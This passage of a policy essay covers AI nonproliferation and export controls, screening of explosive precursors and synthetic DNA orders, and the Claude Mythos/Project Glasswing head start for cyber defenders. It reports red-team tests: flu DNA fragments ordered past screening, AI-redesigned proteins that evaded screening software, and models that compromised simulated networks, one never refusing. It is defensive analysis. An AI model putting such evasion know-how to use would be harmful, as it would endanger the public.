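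The disagreement over nonproliferation may be smaller than it looks. Toner finds that many people who call for it, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do seem to want to deny access for the long term. People who want only a delay could avoid a bitter argument by saying so.

### What governments control now

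Governments have mostly tried to control the most advanced AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Its Commerce Department has since issued guidance to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. Data centres that already have the chips may keep running, and experts still worry about Chinese front companies in the supply chain.

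The department also considered licensing chip exports according to how much computing power a buyer wanted. Fudan University describes a draft, leaked in March 2026, whose lowest tier covered orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and appeared to give small buyers a limited exemption. The department withdrew the plan before issuing it. Such a limit might work well against a rival trying to build the best model, but it would eventually fail to keep a fixed capability scarce, because the number of chips needed to reach that capability would fall below 1,000.

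An earlier American rule tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 the department announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models. If the computation needed to match a model falls sixfold a year, a developer could match one at that threshold three years later with about 5 × 10²³ operations, far below the limit. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025. The White House now has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risks, and The Next Web reports that it also leaves out open-source models.

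China's government has begun to consider its own controls, which matters because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Its commerce ministry reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a podcast by the research firm Trivium China. On 16 October 2026, the government published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would apply to Chinese companies that deploy models abroad if those models contain restricted technology, but not to foreigners who use a model over the internet.

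The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, since nobody can recall what is already public. The licensing could matter more, because it might give officials a way to delay the release of a particularly dangerous model, though it might also become a formality.

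Preventing misuse is one stated aim of China's draft export controls, but much of the draft concerns national advantage and state secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or important government work. Neither technology would be of much use to a terrorist seeking help with a virus.

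Even a complete halt to Chinese releases would not have kept frontier capabilities scarce for much longer. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models, open-weight models would have been about six months behind that day instead of three, or less if a company in a third country had published a better model than Ergo.

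## Screening buyers of explosives ingredients and synthetic DNA

Once people can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, no government can withdraw the explanation. But people still need physical ingredients to make the weapon, and they usually have to buy them. A government can allow the sale of a dangerous product while requiring sellers to check each order and customer.

Screening buyers is more complicated than a ban, but it lets farmers keep buying fertiliser and medical researchers keep buying DNA. Sellers check whether a purchase makes sense, rather than investigating what a known suspect has bought, so they don't need a list of suspects and can ignore the millions of people who never try to buy the product.

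### Dynamite and the first licences

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and miners, quarrymen and railway builders were soon buying it in large amounts. It was also small enough to carry into a café in a coat pocket, as the writer Steven Johnson notes in 99% Invisible's *The Infernal Machine*. Irish nationalists bombed railway stations and Parliament in London in the 1880s, and a wave of anarchist attacks began spreading across the West that same decade, according to *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*.

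In *Power to the People*, Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, treats dynamite as an "open" technology, which ordinary people can buy and adapt, unlike "closed" technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments keep to themselves. Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to a review in War on the Rocks. This suggests that attacks followed the supply of dynamite. However, manufacturers tended to build near mines and industrial cities, which also had more angry workers, more targets and more newspapers to report a bombing.

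Britain's first modern licensing law, the Explosives Act of 1875, came before most of these attacks and was mainly meant to prevent accidents. A barge carrying gunpowder had blown up on a London canal in 1874. The act required licences for factories and large stores, made shopkeepers register, and banned sales to young children. Parliament dealt with deliberate attacks in 1883, during the Irish bombings, with a law that required people found with explosives in suspicious circumstances to show a lawful purpose.

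Germany went further in 1884 by requiring police permission, with some exceptions, to make, sell or own explosives. Dealers also had to keep a register of where their stock came from and where it went. The United States introduced federal licences for buyers in 1917, but only for wartime, and had no permanent federal system until 1970.

Miners could still get dynamite under all these laws. Bombings had become rarer in Britain and France by about 1900, but policing and politics were also changing, so it is hard to say how much the licences contributed.

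### How the European rule works

A licence to buy dynamite does little to stop someone who makes explosives at home from ordinary products. Regulators call these ingredients precursors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, puts them in two groups:

- Restricted precursors include strong hydrogen peroxide and nitromethane, a fuel for model aircraft. Members of the public may not buy, own or use them above set concentrations without a licence.
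- Reportable precursors include calcium nitrate, a fertiliser. Anyone may buy them, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases.

A sale of a restricted precursor works as follows:

1. A business customer proves its identity and states its trade and what it will use the product for. A member of the public shows a licence.
2. The seller checks that the order is plausible for that customer.
3. If the order looks suspicious, the seller can refuse it and must report it to the authorities within 24 hours, even if the customer has left without buying anything.
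4. The seller keeps business customers' statements for 18 months so that inspectors can check them.

Grounds for suspicion include an unusually large order, a customer who can't explain what the product is for, and a refusal to show identification. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of reportable precursors, as well as thefts and significant losses.

Each country decides whether to issue licences at all. Officials consider whether the applicant needs the product, could use something else, has a criminal record and can store it safely. The European Union caps the concentration a licence can allow. It argues that the public has only "negligible legitimate use" for anything stronger, because a weaker product or an alternative would do the same job. Where that is true, a restriction barely inconveniences honest buyers.

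### The lapse of the American programme

The main American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, focused on the places that store dangerous chemicals. From 2007 it required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards, covering matters such as fences, computer systems and staff checks. It applied to about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Such rules can stop a thief or a hostile employee, but they do little to stop an attacker from buying the chemicals.

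The programme ended on 28 July 2023, when its legal authority expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection blocked the bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Six months later, ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported that the one senator who opposed the programme showed no sign of allowing a vote on a new bill.

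The programme had not returned by September 2026. Site owners now decide how much security they need, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, can offer only voluntary help. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

Officials and companies told GAO that the worst loss was a service that checked about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. The service cost the agency about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that the agency find a way to offer such checks voluntarily, but the agency disagreed.

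### Do these rules prevent attacks?

The European Union states in its 2019 regulation that the previous rules, from 2013, had "contributed to reducing the threat". The amount of precursors on public sale had certainly fallen, but this does not prove that there were fewer attacks, and the legislators were also defending their own policy. The official guidance for sellers, Fecc's *Guidelines Explosives Precursors* (2024), describes the threat from home-made explosives as still high.

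Two cases from 2011 show how the rules can succeed or fail. A chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents found that he had been planning a bombing, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison. In Oslo, Anders Breivik killed eight people with a fertiliser bomb. He had registered a farm business, which made his fertiliser purchase look normal. Norwegian customs officers had passed his name to the security police because of an earlier purchase from Poland, but the police didn't follow it up in time.

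The supplier's suspicion was useful because the FBI acted on it. These checks work best against buyers who haven't prepared a good explanation for their order, and they need police with enough time to read the reports.

The agency responsible for the American programme told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of the programme's lapse. Even a careful study comparing the years before and after would struggle, because attacks are so rare. If terrorists used stolen chemicals once every 20 years on average under the programme, and its end doubled that rate, the chance of three years without an attack would fall only from 86 to 74 per cent. Three years without an attack would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the programme had worked.

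### How sellers screen DNA orders

DNA carries genetic instructions in a sequence of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, which biologists write as letters. A customer can send a sequence to a gene synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

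The same service could supply someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus, although the buyer would still need the laboratory skill to use it. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly vetted the order, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recount. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen their orders. The usual procedure has five steps:

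1. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a member of staff looks at the order. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with their harmless relatives.
3. The company checks the customer's identity, employer, publications and presence on any sanctions list.
4. If the sequence really is dangerous, it asks why the customer needs it and whether a safety committee has approved the work.
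5. The company sends the DNA or refuses the order, keeps a record, and reports any serious suspicion to the authorities.

Hydrogen peroxide is the same product whether a hairdresser or a bomber orders it, so a chemical supplier has to judge the customer. A DNA company can learn more from the order itself, because the sequence is evidence of what the customer could make. This is one reason why IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which compared more than 200 possible points of control, rates synthetic DNA as the most promising. Sentinel Bio staff wrote the essay, and their employer funds screening projects, which gave them some reason to favor that conclusion.

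Companies don't fully agree on which DNA sequences are dangerous. Screening tools use different methods and databases, according to *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. A voluntary industry group has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but IFP notes that no government has issued a standard that is detailed enough.

### Two tests of the screening

With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. He told a Senate committee that his team had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies (Esvelt, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Thirty-six of them sent fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium, according to the Genetic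 Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof of safety approval.

Some people in the field dispute the test's methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies, some with industry and government involvement, also found screening inadequate. The consortium members' failure is the most worrying because they had all promised to screen. All 12 would probably have satisfied a rule that only required companies to declare that they screen.

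In the other test, which a team that included Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025, AI tools redesigned proteins of concern so that screening programs often missed the DNA that encoded them. The programs looked for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, and the redesigned versions were no longer similar enough. The developers learned of the problem before publication and updated their programs, which then caught most of the redesigned sequences.

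A redesigned protein is dangerous only if it still works. In laboratory tests on harmless proteins, similar redesigns did not reliably keep their function, so IFP does not consider redesigned proteins the most urgent weakness in screening. Some companies don't screen orders at all, so an attacker has little need for AI. But AI design tools are improving, and some developers are building software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of only checking whether it resembles known threats.

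### The law in late 2026

The United States first tied screening to research money in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that framework within 90 days, and the White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
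- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 bases or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A researcher's institution can lose federal funding for up to five years if it breaks the rules.

NIST will also send test orders to suppliers, which addresses the weakness Esvelt found. But the policy depends on government funding, and a future president can change it. It also doesn't cover privately funded work, which makes up about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

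The European Commission proposed a wider law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024, though IFP reports that the British government has named mandatory screening as a priority.

| | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and companies that want to supply them | In force in stages until October 2027 |
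| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | A proposal, which Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt in 2027 |
| Britain | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Published in 2024 |

### Sellers who don't screen

Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA suppliers, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Others may screen without announcing it. The market for gene-length DNA is more concentrated, with about 200 suppliers, and IFP places roughly 70 per cent of them in China, the United States and the European Union.

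A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the remaining sellers matter. Suppose a would-be attacker chooses sellers at random, and those that screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders. Half of all refusals lead to an arrest, and after the other half the attacker tries again. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen seller refuses, the chance that the attacker eventually gets the DNA is:

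(1 − q) / (1 − q + q/2)

| Share of sellers that screen | Chance that the first order succeeds | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

The result depends heavily on an optimistic assumption about arrests. If refusals never led to an arrest, a patient attacker would succeed in every row by trying enough sellers. Reporting a suspicious order therefore matters at least as much as refusing it.

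IFP used a more detailed model that also included people who don't order at all because of screening. IFP found that screening has little benefit when few companies do it, but that the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 or 60 per cent do. Its target is for 80 per cent of companies to screen, provided that an attacker can't tell which ones don't.

IFP compares this uncertainty to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. However, a professional car thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter eventually. Someone planning a single biological attack may need only a few orders, so they would be much less deterred if only a small share of companies screened their customers.

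The new American policy may also make the uncertainty harder to preserve. To comply, researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could use the same information to avoid those suppliers. A law that covered every seller in a country would largely remove this problem there.

Rules in a large market can influence sellers elsewhere. Americans buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and foreign companies want their business. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, belongs to the industry consortium even though China has no national screening policy. A company that sells only to private customers in a country without a screening rule has no such incentive.

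### The cost to honest buyers

Checking a DNA sequence is cheap. Several screening programs are free, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which makes it harder for a small company to argue that it can't afford one. Checking a customer costs more, because someone may have to read publications and telephone an employer. According to IFP, one study put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. On a $70 order from a new customer, those costs would be about 20 per cent and less than 2 per cent of the price.

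Delays and false alarms are harder to quantify. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and their software flags one in 200 harmless orders. Staff would have to check about 5,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. Most checks would take minutes, but the software would regularly flag orders from a scientist working on a vaccine for a dangerous disease. IFP suggests a credential that researchers would earn once and then use with every seller, and perhaps with AI companies too.

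Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for checks that their competitors skip. Many have therefore asked for a law that requires screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Free tools and clear public standards would reduce that problem.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, according to IFP. Most of the benefit would come from avoiding pandemics. Any such estimate depends on how likely an attack with synthetic DNA is, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The costs are much better known, and low enough that screening would be worthwhile even if an attack were quite unlikely.

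### What a seller can't see

A laboratory can also print its own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser. The seller sees the purchase of the machine but not what it makes. The American policy requires new machines to run only jobs that verified software has approved. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the machines that laboratories already own, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it. Few laboratories have them so far, and IFP argues that building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

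Responsibility can also become unclear when several companies are involved in a sale. A distributor may buy DNA from a manufacturer and pass it to a laboratory the manufacturer has never heard of. IndiaBioscience reports that participants in an Indian discussion found this perhaps the hardest problem, because most of the country's supply goes through distributors. They suggested that research institutions' existing safety committees should check who is ordering and why. American guidance asks everyone in the chain to verify the next recipient when a sequence is dangerous and to record the transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

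A similar gap appears when a customer splits an order among several sellers, since each seller sees only its own part. Esvelt considers this a weakness of the new policy. Companies could compare orders through a shared clearing house, and some have begun to plan one, but they would have to protect their customers' unpublished research from competitors. Chemical suppliers have the same problem, although the police may notice if two shops report the same buyer.

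A bomber uses up explosives ingredients and has to buy more for another attack, which gives sellers another chance to notice, whereas a virus copies itself, so a single successful purchase could be enough. DNA screening therefore needs to be more reliable than explosives screening, yet it still has weaker legal backing in most countries.

Screening buyers can't stop people who don't need to buy anything. Someone with a live pathogen can modify it without ordering a whole genome, which is why IFP wants tighter control of the collections that store pathogens. Bruce Ivins, the army vaccine researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax at work, so he would probably have passed any customer check.

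## Giving defenders a head start

Supporters of giving defenders a head start expect a dangerous capability to spread, so they want the people who run hospitals, banks and power stations to have it first. Those defenders can then fix flaws, leaving fewer weaknesses for attackers to find once they have the capability too. Defenders don't need to know who the attackers are, because nobody can exploit a flaw that has been fixed. The head start lasts a few months, or a few years at best, whereas DNA companies will have to screen orders for as long as synthetic DNA can be dangerous.

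### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the period between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer." During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the new model to look for weaknesses, but much of the work Toner suggests doesn't require AI, such as teaching infrastructure companies about the coming threat and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack.

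There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and researchers can foresee the capability sooner, so that defenders start earlier:

buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders learn what is coming

If anyone will be able to download a capable model in November, defenders who first hear of its abilities in April have seven months to prepare. A test that predicted those abilities in January would give them ten, without delaying anyone's access. For example, Toner took OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats as a clear enough forecast to start preparing at once.

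A head start helps defenders only if they can finish the whole repair before it ends. To repair a software flaw, people have to find it, confirm it, write a fix and install the fix. Suppose finding a flaw takes a month, confirming it and writing a fix take two weeks each, and a hospital installs updates twice a year. The repair can then take eight months. An AI model that finds the flaw in a day cuts this only to about seven months, because the fix may still wait six months for the hospital's next update.

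Toner doesn't expect the buffer to always be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and defenders would get no warning.

### From the Morris worm to the 90-day rule

Software engineers have been arranging smaller head starts since the late 1980s. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got in by exploiting flaws in common programs and guessing weak passwords. Morris seems to have wanted it to spread quietly, but it kept copying itself onto machines that already had it, until they were too slow to use. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

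Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon worked out how to stop the 1988 Morris worm. But many administrators didn't receive the instructions, because they had disconnected their machines from the network to protect them. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate the response to future incidents. Many countries now have a similar team.

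CERT also collected reports of flaws and passed them privately to the companies responsible. At first it published nothing until a fix was ready, and critics complained that some companies took years. Other researchers published flaws immediately to force a repair, which told attackers about them as well. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to whoever maintains the software.
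2. The maintainer confirms the flaw and writes a fix, called a patch.
3. The maintainer releases the patch, and users install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details after a set time, even if the maintainer has not finished.

In 2000, CERT adopted a 45-day limit on keeping reported software flaws private. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is now to disclose a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The deadline gives slow companies a reason to fix flaws faster. But it suits researchers who find a few flaws at a time and maintainers with enough staff to fix them, and in 2026 an AI model began finding thousands.

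### The Mythos releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, and kept it from everyone else. The members were mostly American companies, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

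On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and reportedly NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

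A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards were strong partly because they were imprecise. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, and that Anthropic accepted this would affect some legitimate security work. Organisations in the restricted programme could move to Mythos 5, a modest improvement on the Preview.

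The US government interrupted the plan in June, when it ordered Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. The order came less than two weeks after the White House had set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). Officials also held back OpenAI's latest model, and lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations.

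On 21 August Anthropic widened access in a different way, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a tool called Claude Security, and other security companies began building the model into their products. Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The fund provides credits for using Claude rather than cash, though Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in direct donations.

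In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, again only to vetted users. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it scored 89.6 per cent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 78.3 per cent for the previous version.

### Terms of access

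Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members, but security teams can now apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program. The programme began in the spring, when Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the version launched on 6 October, which has three levels of access and includes Mythos. The public models still block most cybersecurity work, so professionals who don't qualify have a much less useful tool. Anthropic vets biologists through a separate programme.

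Applicants need a legitimate purpose, such as looking for flaws in systems they have permission to test. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It needs to do this because a dishonest employee of a respectable company will probably pass a check on identity and employer, whether they are applying for Mythos or ordering DNA.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $1,000. Many small organisations could afford such a scan more easily than someone to deal with the results.

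Claude Security avoids some of the vetting by giving customers only the results of a scan. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives a list of flaws and suggested patches can't ask Mythos to write the attack. However, a flaw in open-source code exists in every copy, so a criminal could in principle submit the code as his own and find ways into other people's systems. He would still have to build the attack with another model or by himself.

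OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different order. According to Axios, it released its GPT-5.5 model widely, then gave vetted researchers and organisations a less restricted version for finding flaws, studying malware and working out how attacks had been carried out. Anthropic had started with the vetted users. Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's scheme and then applied for Anthropic's, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

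### Thousands found, hundreds fixed

The Glasswing members found their first 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs soon fell behind. The May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Garrity (2026), who works for a company that sells data about software flaws.

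| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 8% or 17% |

The September figures differ because Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and its dashboard listed 421. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most maintainers still had time left. By September, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws in the May count. Even if all 421 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them.

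Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduces it, checks whether a fix exists and writes a detailed report. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. At the September pace of about 550 ledger entries a month, the remaining suspected flaws would take more than three years to process, though some will turn out to be trivial or false.

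Companies that fix their own code can move much faster because they can give the work to paid staff instead of waiting for volunteers. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a less powerful model than Mythos.

The model also overrates the severity of flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 open-source findings that it had rated high or critical, and confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws but only 62 per cent as high or critical. Garrity found a similar gap between Claude's ratings and maintainers' ratings, and also found that the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones.

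The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that doesn't excuse a ledger and a dashboard that show different numbers of fixed flaws.

In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects and promised to provide engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

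### Was there a lead to use?

Withholding a model gives defenders an advantage only if attackers can't do the same things with another one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* treats this as the main point of dispute, because if older models could do most of what Mythos did, Anthropic had much less reason to restrict it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to break in. On tests that mostly measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

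The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it reported five problems, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools.

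Small open models can also reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased, according to two studies described in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. This challenges Anthropic's account, although recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a large program for one that may not exist. The restriction probably did more to keep attackers from building exploits quickly than to keep them from finding flaws. Defenders could have started much of their search for flaws earlier, with models they already had.

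The British government's tests support the claim about attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a whole simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No one was defending that network, so a well-guarded company might fare much better.

Open-weight models soon followed. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in that attack, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to CAISI. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then matched Mythos 5 on new simulated networks. On one of them, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to be meaningful. A successful attack cost about $42, and AISI didn't have to bypass any safeguards because the model never refused.

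Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights seven months after Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5. Martin notes that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest test, which two newer OpenAI models have since completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so defenders' next head start has already begun.

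### Who counts as a defender

Private companies now decide which security firms, hospitals and governments get the best tools first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a security firm without it could lose customers to a rival that has it. Axios adds that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone.

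Someone has to choose who gets access, however, if the model is too dangerous for general release but too useful to withhold. An application process is fairer than an invitation list, and a firm that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. Governments have more authority to choose, but they may choose badly. The June order, for example, sorted users by nationality, although defenders abroad protect much of the same software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that hurried decisions tend to rest on thin evidence, and want the US government to build up its technical staff and develop standard tests before the next such model arrives. Published criteria and a right of appeal would improve the process whether companies or governments choose.

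Small organisations and poorer countries have usually had to wait longest for access. In August, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, told local defenders in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* that for now they could apply only for less restricted versions of Anthropic's less powerful models, with Mythos-level access to follow. By then the first Glasswing members had been using Mythos for four months.

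The best reply is that those members maintain software that everyone uses. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The patch protects customers in Bangkok as well as Boston, but only if their devices receive the update, and cheap devices often don't. Patches to widely used software also don't fix flaws in the booking system that a local contractor wrote for a clinic ten years ago.

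A head start also helps only the defenders who use it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers and lock their files. Most of the victims could have installed the patch but hadn't. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments.

A patch can increase the risk for people who delay installing it, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. AI makes that comparison quicker. Anthropic therefore advises companies to test and install updates sooner, and to use precautions that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

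The delay still helped. Mozilla's users are safer because of the 271 repairs, whatever happened to the open-source backlog. But the money and attention went first to finding flaws, which Mythos had made easy, and too little went to the volunteers who had to fix them. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support towards repair.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a head start of a few weeks might have been enough for the companies that control important software. Judging by the backlog, this seems true of Mozilla but much too optimistic for volunteers. They expect biology to require a far longer wait, because a government can't develop a vaccine or stockpile equipment as quickly as a company can update a browser. Holding back a model for seven months would do little against a new disease unless preparations had begun well before anyone trained the model.

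## Resilience: reducing the damage when attacks come

Some attacks will succeed even if every hospital and bank makes good use of a head start. Resilience limits the harm from these attacks, usually without anyone needing to know who or what caused it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

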